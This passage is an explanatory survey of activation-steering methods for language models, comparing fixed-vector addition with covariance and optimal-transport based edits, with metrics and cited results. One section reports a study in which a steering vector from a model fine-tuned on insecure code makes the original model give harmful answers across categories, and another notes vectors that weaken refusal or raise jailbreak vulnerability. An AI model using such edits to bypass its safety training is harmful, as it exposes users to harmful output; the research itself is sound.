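# Steering Language Models by Reshaping Activation Distributions, Compared with Adding a Fixed Vector

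## Activations, steering and the statistics the comparison needs

Activation steering techniques change what a language model writes by editing its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. The edit usually adds one fixed vector to every activation. Newer methods instead describe how activations are distributed over texts that show a behaviour and over texts that do not, then move the whole of one distribution onto the other. Both approaches are attractive in practice because, as Braun (2025) explains in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the parameters unchanged and adds little overhead at run time.

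The fuller description is useful if it makes steering more controllable or more faithful. Controllable means that the behaviour changes predictably with the strength setting across models, layers and tasks. Faithful means that steered text resembles what the model writes when it shows the behaviour naturally, with the rest of the content intact.

### From texts to an edit

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for it, called the activation or hidden state, h. In Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list can hold 2,304 numbers. Each number is a coordinate, so an activation is a point in 2,304-dimensional space.

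A researcher builds an edit from two sets of example texts, a source set without the wanted behaviour and a target set with it. To reduce toxicity, for example, the source set contains toxic sentences and the target set contains harmless ones. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 72 pairs of model-written responses for each concept. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, but only one expresses the concept. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) uses 700 sentences containing a concept and 700 random sentences about other things.

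The choice of texts matters because an edit picks up every systematic difference between the sets, including unwanted ones. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) drew about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics and built a steering vector from the resulting means. It scored 46% lower than a vector built from balanced data. Copying more of the target distribution does not by itself prevent this, because the unwanted topic is part of what is copied.

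A text of fifty tokens yields fifty activations at each layer. Before fitting anything, most methods pool these into one vector, either by taking their mean or by keeping only the last token's activation. If the texts have similar lengths, mean pooling hardly affects a difference of means, because the average of the text means is close to the average over all tokens. But it reduces variance, so the pooled activations are less spread out than the single-token activations the edit is later applied to. Rodríguez and colleagues tested both kinds of pooling on Gemma2-2B. The unedited model had a toxicity of 4.17% and an accuracy of 53.1% on a general-knowledge test. Maps fitted on last-token activations reduced these to 0.47% and 48.5%, while maps fitted with mean pooling reduced them to 0.70% and 51.9%.

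The edit sits at one or more chosen layers. When the model computes h there, the program replaces it with a new vector h′, and the later layers carry on from h′. The same thing happens for the next token. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, apply their edit at every token of the prompt as well as every generated one. Fixed-vector steering, or a mean shift, is

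h′ = h + αv, with v = m₁ − m₀,

where m₀ is the mean activation of the source set, m₁ the mean of the target set, and α the strength. Conventions for α vary. Ong and colleagues scale v to length 1 and multiply by a factor that depends on the layer, while Xenos and colleagues scale the push to the length of each token's own activation. An α of 2 in one paper therefore has no fixed relation to an α of 2 in another.

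An affine edit multiplies by a matrix W and then adds a vector b:

h′ = Wh + b.

If W is the identity matrix, the affine map Wh + b only adds a fixed vector to the activation h. If W is diagonal, it rescales each coordinate separately. Any other W mixes coordinates. Adding a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount, whereas an affine map moves it by (W − I)h + b, which depends on h. Many of these methods set their strength with a number λ between 0 (no edit) and 1 (the full map): h′ = (1 − λ)h + λ(Wh + b).

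### Two clouds of points

Suppose each activation had only two coordinates, so that we could plot it as a dot on a sheet of paper. The activations from the source texts form a round cloud near the lower left corner. Those from the target texts form a long, thin cloud further to the right, which slopes upward from left to right.

The mean is the centre of a cloud. The variance of a coordinate is the average squared distance from the mean along that coordinate, and its square root, the standard deviation σ, gives a typical width. The covariance of coordinates j and k describes the cloud's tilt. It is the average of (hⱼ − mⱼ)(hₖ − mₖ), which is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The round cloud has a correlation near 0 and the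 tilted one near 1.

A mean shift moves the round cloud until its centre matches the target's, but leaves it round. Some of its dots then lie on either side of the thin target cloud, where the unedited model rarely produces activations, so these dots are off-distribution. A per-coordinate map can also correct the cloud's width and height, but it cannot tilt the cloud, which requires a matrix with off-diagonal entries.

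Matching one activation distribution to another is easy in theory, but with 2,304 coordinates it means estimating 2,304 means, 2,304 variances and a covariance matrix with about 2.66 million distinct entries. A few hundred example texts are not enough to determine these without further assumptions, and distribution-matching methods differ largely in the assumptions they make.

### The cheapest way to move a distribution

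Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Peyré and Cuturi (2018) explain it in *Computational Optimal Transport* with an example of warehouses and factories. Each warehouse holds some raw material, each factory needs some, and shipping a unit from warehouse i to factory j has a price. A transport plan, or coupling, is a table whose entry Pᵢⱼ is the amount shipped from i to j. Each row must add up to that warehouse's stock, and each column to that factory's need. The optimal plan is the cheapest one that meets these conditions. A plan may split one warehouse's stock among several factories, whereas a transport map T sends everything at a point x to the single destination T(x).

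In steering, the source activations are the warehouses, the target activations are the factories, and the price is the squared distance between two points. The cost of the best plan is the squared Wasserstein distance:

W₂²(source, target) = the minimum over all plans P of Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖².

With a single coordinate, sorting both lists and pairing them in order minimizes the total squared distance. For source values 1, 2, 3 and target values 2, 4, 9, this gives squared distances of 1, 4 and 36, which add up to 41. Sending 1 to 4 and 2 to 2 instead raises the total to 45. In general, if a < a′ and b < b′, sending a to b′ and a′ to b gives a total that is 2(a′ − a)(b′ − b) larger than pairing them in order, so putting a crossed pair in order never increases the total. For continuous distributions, sorting becomes matching quantiles, so the value that exceeds 30% of the source goes to the value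 that exceeds 30% of the target. The map is T = F₁⁻¹ ∘ F₀, where F₀ and F₁ give the fraction of the source and target distributions at or below a value.

For two one-dimensional Gaussians, or bell curves, Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, gives the map and the distance:

T(x) = m₁ + (σ₁/σ₀)(x − m₀), and W₂² = (m₀ − m₁)² + (σ₀ − σ₁)².

A mean shift removes the first term of the distance and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. A source value of 2 is two standard deviations above the source mean. The transport map sends it to 4, which is two standard deviations above the target mean. The mean shift sends it to 5, which is four standard deviations above the target mean, and only about three in 100,000 target values are higher than that.

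When σ₀ and σ₁ are equal, the ratio in the formula is 1 and T(x) becomes x + m₁ − m₀, a mean shift. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that the same holds in any number of dimensions, where steering by the difference of means is the optimal transport map between two Gaussians only if their covariances are equal. For distributions of other shapes, a mean shift is the optimal map only if the target is an exact shifted copy of the source.

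Real activations do not meet this condition. Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the standard deviations of Gemma2-2B's activations and found that they differed between toxic and non-toxic sentences. This may not harm the generated text, because the later layers may tolerate activations with the right mean and the wrong spread. Only experiments on the output can settle whether they do.

Matching a distribution also does not determine a unique map. In the example above, 3 + 0.5x and 3 − 0.5x both produce the target distribution exactly, but 3 − 0.5x reverses the order, so the highest source values become the lowest target values. Requiring the least movement rules out this reversal. The hope is that an activation that moves only a short way keeps most of what it encoded about topic and wording, but squared distance between activations does not measure meaning, so this also needs testing on text.

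### Measuring the effect and the damage

Toxicity is the most common test case. Rodríguez and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings known to lead to toxic continuations, and had each model complete them. A small classifier labelled 4.17% of unedited Gemma2-2B's completions toxic, while a second language model, prompted to judge toxicity, labelled 13.42% toxic. The measured rate depends heavily on the classifier, so only rates from the same classifier are comparable.

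Perplexity is the usual stand-in for fluency. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A model that always hesitated between ten equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 10. Steering papers use it in two ways that are easy to confuse:

- The edited model scores a fixed text. Rodríguez and colleagues use 20,000 Wikipedia sentences. A rise shows that the edit has made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.
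- A separate, unedited model scores what the edited model wrote. Here the scorer is Mistral-7B, and a rise shows that the output has become less like ordinary text.

The two perplexity measures don't always change together. ActAdd, an early method that adds a vector computed from a single pair of prompts, raised Gemma2-2B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.98 to 14.69 but left the perplexity of its generated text almost unchanged at 6.67. The second measure also has weaknesses, since repetitive text can score well and grammatical text can score badly when steering moves it to an unusual topic.

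The standard test of abilities unrelated to the steering is MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, where guessing scores 25%. Unedited Gemma2-2B scores 53.1%, and unedited Llama3-8B, a larger open model from Meta, scores 65.3%.

Many behaviours have no ready-made classifier, so researchers ask another language model to grade the output. Yang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, which grades each response 0, 1 or 2 on how clearly it expresses the target concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a response graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0, so a response with a fluency grade of 0 scores 0 however clearly it expresses the concept.

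Scores from model judges need checking. Ong and colleagues had a model from a different family regrade part of their data, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. The human study by Xenos and colleagues is better evidence, because two models can share a bias. In that study, 23 raters graded 296 outputs and ranked the steering methods in the same order as the model judge.

None of these numbers directly measures faithfulness. If a model answered every hostile prompt with a pleasant remark about the weather, its replies would have a perfect toxicity score and low perplexity. Among the measures here, only a relevance grade would reflect their failure to address the prompts.

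### Why the comparison has to be at equal effect

Every steering method has a strength setting, and raising it generally produces more of the target behaviour but also more damage. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of a wide range of methods on two Gemma-2 models and found that the average damage, taken over eleven kinds of degradation, generally grew with the effect. At low strengths, however, some edits improved scores on tasks they did not target. Reversing the direction of the edit removed or reversed the gain, so the improvement came from the particular direction and not from small disturbances in general.

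Comparing methods at only one setting each can mislead. Suppose method A removes 90% of toxic outputs and raises perplexity by 2 points, while method B removes 60% and raises it by 1. B's increase may be smaller only because B steered less strongly, and at 90% removal it might raise perplexity by 3 points. A fair comparison sets each method's strength so that both remove the same share of toxic outputs, then compares the rise in perplexity. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), a study of steering through a model's internal features, reports severe losses of coherence and accuracy at the single strength it tested, but notes that the losses may be specific to that setting.

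The strength parameters α and λ have different units, so setting them to the same number does not make a comparison fair. In a test by Rodríguez and colleagues that induced chosen concepts in Gemma2-2B, the concept appeared most often at a strength of about 1 for a per-coordinate affine map and about 2.5 for a mean shift. Comparing both at 1 would have tested the affine map near its most effective strength and the mean shift well below its own.

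Many papers set a limit on the damage and report the largest effect within it. Xenos and colleagues require fluency and adherence to the prompt to stay above 85% on most of their benchmarks. For toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues pick the strength with the lowest toxicity among those that raise Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1 point. This is much better than comparing methods at a single arbitrary setting, but methods that meet the limit can still do different amounts of damage. On Gemma2-2B, a mean shift raised perplexity by 0.23, while ITI-C, which adds a vector taken from a linear classifier, raised it by 0.92, and both met the limit. A full sweep of strengths avoids this problem because readers can compare the damage at any level of effect that both methods reach.

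## Adding a fixed vector: what it changes and what it damages

Fixed-vector steering took its present form in three methods from 2023, which Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, describe side by side. Activation Addition (ActAdd), by Turner and colleagues, subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of a contrasting prompt. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), by Li and colleagues, works on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. It looks for heads whose output linearly predicts whether a statement is truthful, then shifts the output of those heads in the truthful direction. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), by Panickssery and colleagues, returns to subtraction but averages over many pairs of texts:

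v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)],

where xᵢ⁺ shows the behaviour and xᵢ⁻ does not. An average of differences equals the difference of the averages, so the CAA vector is the difference of means. ActAdd is roughly the case N = 1.

The difference of means has remained the default because it needs no training and few examples. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 pairs per behaviour. A more elaborate procedure may also produce nearly the same direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression classifier to separate honest from dishonest responses, and its direction closely matched the difference of means at every layer. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, helped the reputation of simple methods because they outperformed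 sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into separate features). But Herbster and colleagues note that plain prompting also beat steering on that benchmark.

A fixed vector can steer better when it is trained by gradient descent than when it is computed as a difference of means. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of vector on Gemma-2-9B. On ten AxBench concepts, the difference of means had an overall score of 1.06 out of 2, while the trained vectors scored between 1.45 and 1.65. On a test of psychopathic tendencies, the difference of means raised accuracy from 50% to only 53%, while the trained vectors raised it to between 97% and 99%. A distribution method that beats only the difference of means may therefore owe its advantage to a poor choice of fixed vector for the comparison.

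### What happens to the rest of the output

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested the difference of means on 50 behaviours, ranging from personality traits to impersonations of famous scientists. They added each vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model, and 71.3 compared with 69.4 on misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Steering did far worse than prompting on public figures (51.4 compared with 89.1), where the model has to supply details of a person's life.

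Steering made the text much worse. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, while relevance to the question averaged 44.0, against roughly 79 and 82 for the two prompted models. These averages pool all trials, so they do not compare the methods at equal effect, and a well-chosen strength may do much less harm. In a sweep of strengths from 1 to 20, expression of the trait typically increased, peaked at a low or moderate value and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) similarly reports that, before the peak, higher strength brings in more of the concept but steadily reduces fluency and instruction following.

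Averages also hide failures on individual inputs. Azizi and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues in which the CAA vector moved behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. Across 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about model behaviour, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the source and target sets were well separated along the vector. But Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the size of the gap between positive and negative examples. Both results can hold, because two sets with a large gap between their means can still overlap if they are widely spread. If this explains the difference, the means alone are a poor guide to whether a mean shift will work.

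### Side effects in fluent text

Ong and colleagues looked for changes that are harder to notice than incoherence because the text is still fluent. They defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, concision and refusal, and built a difference-of-means vector for each. On each of three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B), between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. For each of these vectors, they found the range of strengths that did not produce degenerate text, chose five from it and generated four answers per strength to up to 96 prompts. A separate model graded every answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. The slope of a behaviour's grade against steering strength measures how much steering one behaviour changes another.

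Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for every steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, while random vectors changed the grades by about 0.007 points. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers explained about 64% of the variance in the effects.

Researchers cannot reliably predict a vector's side effects by checking how closely its direction matches those of known vectors. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements reached 23%. Part of the reason is that similarity is symmetric, while the effects of steering are not. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing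 uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, and no symmetric measure can predict both. A wide angle to the refusal direction does not show that a vector is safe either, because similarity to that direction had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal.

Measuring perplexity would not reveal most of these changes, and checking that activations stay in their usual range might not either, because a model that has become terser and less cautious still writes ordinary text.

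The spread of an effect can be dangerous when the vector encodes something harmful. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, becomes harmful in unrelated areas too. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this without changing the steered model's weights. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the copy and the original on the same 6,000 programming prompts, and averaged the difference between their activations to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the original model produced coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of harmful request they tested, including ones unrelated to code. Without the vector, the model almost never gave such answers. Vectors derived from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects.

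These vectors come from a model fine-tuned on unsafe examples, so the experiment does not show that a vector for politeness or brevity would cause broad misalignment. There is some evidence that vectors with harmless aims can cause milder harm. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which vectors for structured output formats such as JSON made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

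### Leaving the region that later layers can read

To explain why a stronger push damages the text, Xu and colleagues propose that training concentrates activations in a limited region and that the later layers can reliably decode only activations in or near it. A small push leaves an activation close to this region, while a large one moves it off-distribution.

To put this in numbers, they take a question with two matched answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. Utility is the log-odds of their combined probability, which falls when the model shifts probability to anything else, including gibberish. With α for the strength, their model is

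preference = (aα + b) · D(α) + c,

utility = u · D(α) + w,

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p).

D represents how well the later layers can still decode the activation. It is 1 at α₀, where the pushed activation is closest to the usual region, and falls towards 0 as the strength moves away from α₀. L and p set how fast D falls, and α₀, L and p take different values for positive and negative strengths. The term aα is the push towards the concept.

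If a, u and p are 1, L is 4 and the other constants are 0, then D is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 at strengths of 1, 2 and 4. Utility falls by the same amounts as D, but preference rises from 0.8 to 1 and then returns to 0.8. The formula reproduces the pattern in the 50-behaviour study, where the trait peaked while coherence kept falling.

On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the fitted curves accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most settings. This is only limited support for the explanation, because D alone has three adjustable parameters on each side of zero, and any cause of damage that grows smoothly with strength would give a similar curve. The explanation also assumes a distance from the usual region that the fit does not measure. The same formulas describe edits to the language model's weights, so even if the explanation is right, the problem is not specific to fixed vectors.

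### A small part of the vector that does much of the harm

Azizi and colleagues attribute the problem to the direction of the vector. They examine how sharply the model's behaviour changes when the steering vector v changes slightly. For each behaviour, they choose a token that signals it at the start of an answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and use the negative log-probability of that token as a loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to v, describes the loss's curvature. When v changes slightly, the loss bends strongly along the Hessian's sharp directions and hardly at all along its flat ones.

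The method estimates the 15 sharpest directions from 12 prompts and subtracts the part of v that lies along them:

v_clean = v − P v,

where P projects onto the sharp directions. This part carries only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. At 5%, the cleaned vector keeps √0.95, or about 97%, of the original length, and its cosine similarity with the original is also about 0.97.

Although the correction was small, the cleaned vector outperformed the original in all 25 conditions tested, which covered sentiment, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's misconceptions) and refusal on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The improvement was clearest for refusal. Unedited Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests. A CAA vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered this to between 36% and 44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%. Reversing the CAA vector was less effective,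 giving 68% refusal at one layer where the cleaned vector gave 98%.

Other parts of the evidence are less convincing. Steering with only the sharp part left the unwanted token more likely than the wanted one on 53% to 100% of inputs. However, random vectors did the same on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, so a high rate alone does not show that a direction is unusually harmful. The 25 comparisons also score the target behaviour, not general abilities, so they explain unreliable steering better than they explain lost knowledge or reasoning.

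If the curvature account is right, copying the target distribution may not remove the problem, because the sharp directions come from how later layers respond to changes in activations, not from a mismatch between the source and target distributions. Azizi and colleagues checked whether these were just the directions in which activations vary most, and found no more overlap than between random subspaces. A method that uses only the variances and correlations of activations would therefore have no obvious way to find them.

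The two explanations may still overlap. The check compared sharp directions with those of highest variance, but a fixed vector pushes activations out of their usual region fastest along directions of low variance. If many sharp directions also have low variance, avoiding them would help keep activations in that region. The result does count against raw distance as the cause of the damage, since the cleaned vector moves activations almost as far as the original and works much better.

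### Restoring the norm

Several fixes that need little extra compute keep the single vector and change only how the program applies it. A distribution method has to outperform both these fixes and plain vector addition.

Adding a vector changes both the direction of an activation and its length, or norm. The simplest repair scales the edited activation back to its original norm:

h′ ← h′ · ‖h‖/‖h′‖.

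If an unusual norm caused the damage, rescaling the activations should remove much of it. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this on seven models and four datasets. They chose strengths for the plain and rescaled edits that gave activations the same average angle to the steering vector. The two edits then produced very similar task performance, perplexity and MMLU accuracy.

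In a second experiment, the researchers rotated every activation until its cosine similarity with the steering vector reached a chosen value, then varied the norm separately. At a cosine of 0.7, a strong edit, making the norm 20% larger than the original cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with preserving it. The effect on the task changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Preserving the original norm therefore did not keep the text fluent. Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that a larger norm leaves room for the other information in an activation once the concept takes up much of it.

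Eshraghi and colleagues report a much larger benefit from a package that includes norm restoration. On a subset of their toxicity test with Gemma-2-2B, the package lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30. But the package also limits the push along the vector and penalizes repeated words during generation, and their vector came from a sparse autoencoder. The result therefore doesn't show how much norm restoration contributed.

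### Limiting or targeting the push

The limit in that package is called clamping. It measures how far the edited activation lies along the steering vector, and moves it back if the value falls outside a chosen range. With v scaled to length 1,

s = h′ · v, and h′ ← h′ + (clamp(s) − s)v,

where clamp(s) is s itself inside the range and the nearest limit outside it. An activation that already expresses the concept strongly no longer receives the full extra push.

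Herbster and colleagues compared two methods that vary the steering strength with the activation against steering at a fixed strength, using Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. A system prompt told the models to be dishonest or dismissive, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion. Both methods leave an activation unchanged if it is already on the right side of a boundary between good and bad responses. Otherwise, one method moves it to a set target value along the vector. The other reflects it across the boundary, so an activation 3 units on the wrong side lands 3 units on the right side, while one only 0.1 units on the wrong side moves slightly.

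For each method, the researchers chose the layer and strength that most increased the desired trait while keeping coherence at or above 90% of its normal level. All three methods substantially restored honesty and compassion. Steering with a fixed strength lowered scores the most on MMLU, MT-Bench (a test of conversation) and AlpacaEval (which compares answers to general instructions). It also caused the most repetition over long conversations and was hard to control, since small changes in layer or strength made its results much worse.

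Reflection preserved abilities best. This fits poorly with the idea that a good edit should resemble optimal transport, because reflection reverses the order of the activations it moves, which an optimal map in one dimension never does. Reflection probably does well because it leaves many activations unchanged or barely moves them. Moving activations to a set target preserved abilities nearly as well, except in honesty steering on Llama. There, activations from neutral prompts fell near or below the boundary, so the edit changed them unnecessarily.

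Steering fewer tokens can help too. Eshraghi and colleagues applied their vector to each token with a fixed probability. At a probability of one half, Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 95% of the toxicity reduction it had when they steered every token. On Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition rose as they steered a larger share of tokens.

### Adapting the strength to the target distribution

In-Distribution Steering (IDS) uses more information about the target set, but still pushes along a single vector at each layer. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose the largest strength that keeps each activation within the target distribution. They first project activations onto the few directions that together account for 40% of the variance. They then measure the Mahalanobis distance to the target mean, which counts distance in standard deviations and takes correlations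 into account:

d(x) = √((x − m₁)ᵀ Σ₁⁻¹ (x − m₁)),

where m₁ and Σ₁ are the target set's mean and covariance matrix in the reduced space. The limit is the distance within which 95% of the target examples lie. Setting the distance of h + αv equal to the limit gives a quadratic equation in α, which the program can solve directly for each token. If no strength brings the activation within the limit, IDS chooses the one that brings it closest. It steers only at layers where the vector separates the source and target sets well enough.

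IDS keeps activations within the target distribution but gathers them at its far edge, so it does not reproduce the distribution's spread. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the target has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The limit is about 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, so IDS moves source values of 0 and 2 both to 3.98, while the optimal transport map sends them to 3 and 4.

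Across six models and three sets of open-ended prompts, IDS corrected more unwanted answers than the plain vector. On the study's main score, where 1 means steering corrected every unwanted answer, IDS averaged about 0.55 and the plain vector at strength 1 averaged 0.32. IDS had slightly higher perplexity, at about 4.7 compared with 4.3. Raising the plain vector's strength to 1.5 lowered its score to 0.27 and raised its perplexity to 4.6.

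The plain vector was tested at only two strengths, so this is not a comparison at equal effect. IDS may also have gained from steering more overall. On Gemma-2-2B, its average strength across all layers and tokens was between 0.12 and 0.33, depending on the task, compared with 0.08 for the plain vector.

MERA, a third method in the study, supports the off-distribution explanation more directly than a fitted curve does. It also adapts the strength to each activation, using a linear score, but does not check whether the result remains within the target distribution. On the open-ended refusal task with Gemma-2-2B, its strength averaged 0.28 and its text collapsed into repeated fragments. Its perplexity was 18.1 and its score 0.01, compared with 7.9 and 0.92 for IDS. This suggests that the limit itself matters, although IDS also used less than half of MERA's average strength on that task. The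 plain vector at strength 1 scored 0.93 with a perplexity of 6.9, so a well-chosen fixed strength did as well as IDS's adaptive strength on this model and task.

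## Matching the mean and the covariance

In-Distribution Steering uses the target covariance only to decide how far to push each activation along a fixed vector. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) uses it to choose the edit itself. Among the affine maps that match the source activations to the target statistics, it picks the one that moves them the least on average. This map is a mean shift if only the means must match, and the optimal transport map between two Gaussians if the covariances must match as well.

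### What equal means guarantee

The theory starts from a property called affine guardedness. Let z be a label that records whether an activation h came from the source set or the target set. A linear classifier computes a score w·h + c, and training chooses w and c to make the average loss small. Activations are affinely guarded if the best linear classifier does no better than one that ignores the activation:

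min over w and c of E[L(w·h + c, z)] = min over c of E[L(c, z)],

where E is the average over both sets and L is any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimizes.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when the two sets have the same mean. To see why equal means are enough, consider any linear classifier with a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss over each set is at least the loss at that set's average score. Because the score is linear, the average score is the score of the mean. If both sets have mean m, both average scores are w·m + c. A classifier that always outputs this constant therefore has a loss no higher than the original classifier's.

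Guardedness is a weaker guarantee than its common summary, that no linear classifier can recover the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still distinguish the two sets when their means are equal. Suppose that, on one coordinate, every source activation is 0, while 90% of target activations are 1 and the other 10% are −9. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but a threshold at 0.5 correctly labels all of the source and 90% of the target. Guardedness also does not limit nonlinear classifiers, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear.

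### Why the smallest change is a mean shift

Let d = h′ − h be the displacement of a source activation. For the moved source to have the target's mean, the average of d must be m₁ − m₀. The average squared displacement splits into two parts:

E‖d‖² = ‖m₁ − m₀‖² + E‖d − (m₁ − m₀)‖².

Matching the means fixes the average displacement, so the mean squared displacement is smallest when the variance of the displacement is zero. This happens only if every activation moves by the same vector. The mean shift is therefore the smallest change that matches the means, even when nonlinear maps are allowed. For an affine map, the displacement is d = (W − I)h + b, so a constant d requires W = I as long as the source activations h vary in every direction.

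This result gives the difference of means a justification beyond convenience, but only if the goal is equal means and change is measured by squared distance. It also assumes that the edit applies only to source activations. During generation nobody knows which set an activation belongs to, so Singh and colleagues add a gate, which is a classifier or simple rule that selects the activations to edit.

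### Erasing a concept is different from steering away from it

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the means equal with the least change, but it applies one affine map to all activations and needs no gate. Let m and Σ be the mean and covariance of the two sets combined, and let δ = m₁ − m₀. With two sets, the LEACE formula reduces to

h′ = h − s(h)δ, where s(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

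The linear score s(h) measures how far an activation lies towards the target side, taking correlations into account. Like fixed-vector steering, LEACE moves each activation along the difference of means, but by the amount that brings that activation's score to zero. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that if the activations have mean zero and identity covariance, this is equivalent to removing each activation's component along the steering vector.

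This is the wrong goal for reducing toxicity. LEACE moves both means to the overall mean, which is halfway between them if the sets are the same size, so it also moves harmless activations towards toxic ones. Singh and colleagues warn that a model that can no longer distinguish the two might even write toxic text more often.

*Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference in text by editing an encoder model's vectors for short biographies and using a second model to turn the edited vectors back into text. When the edit matched the mean and covariance of male biographies, annotators read 82% of the originally female biographies as male. When LEACE was used to remove gender from the vectors, annotators read 66% as male, 26% as female and 8% as unclear. The text was not gender-neutral because the second model still had to produce names and pronouns.

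Erasure experiments provide evidence that an edit does less damage if it accounts for correlations. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of seven language models. They compared LEACE with SAL, which removes the same linear information but ignores correlations between coordinates and omits the added vector b. On LLaMA-7B, the loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. LEACE did less damage than SAL on all seven models. Both methods completely erase the concept in the linear sense, so this is close to a comparison at equal effect.

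### Adding the covariance

A mean shift leaves the source covariance Σ₀ as it was. An affine map changes it to WΣ₀Wᵀ, so covariance matching requires WΣ₀Wᵀ = Σ₁. Singh and colleagues call their solution MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals":

W = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2), and b = m₁ − Wm₀.

Here Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives Σ when multiplied by itself, and Σ^(−1/2) is its inverse. We can check the formula by multiplying out WΣ₀W. In the middle, Σ₀^(−1/2) Σ₀ Σ₀^(−1/2) cancels to the identity. The two bracketed square roots then multiply to Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2), and the outer factors of Σ₀^(−1/2) cancel the Σ₀^(1/2) on each side, leaving Σ₁.

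With one coordinate, W is σ₁/σ₀, the ratio in the one-dimensional transport formula. If the covariances are equal, W is the identity and MiMiC is a mean shift. Knott and Smith derived the same matrix in 1984 as the optimal transport map between two Gaussians. A mean and a covariance describe a Gaussian completely, so the map reproduces the target exactly when both distributions are Gaussian. For other distributions, it reproduces only the mean and covariance. If the target has two separate clusters and the source has one, the moved source still has one cluster, whose centre may fall in the empty space between the target's two.

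For example, the source might have mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 1), so its coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1. The target has mean (2, 0) and identity covariance. The mean shift adds (2, 0) to every point. The full map has W = diag(1/2, 1) and b = (2, 0), so it halves the first coordinate before adding 2 to it.

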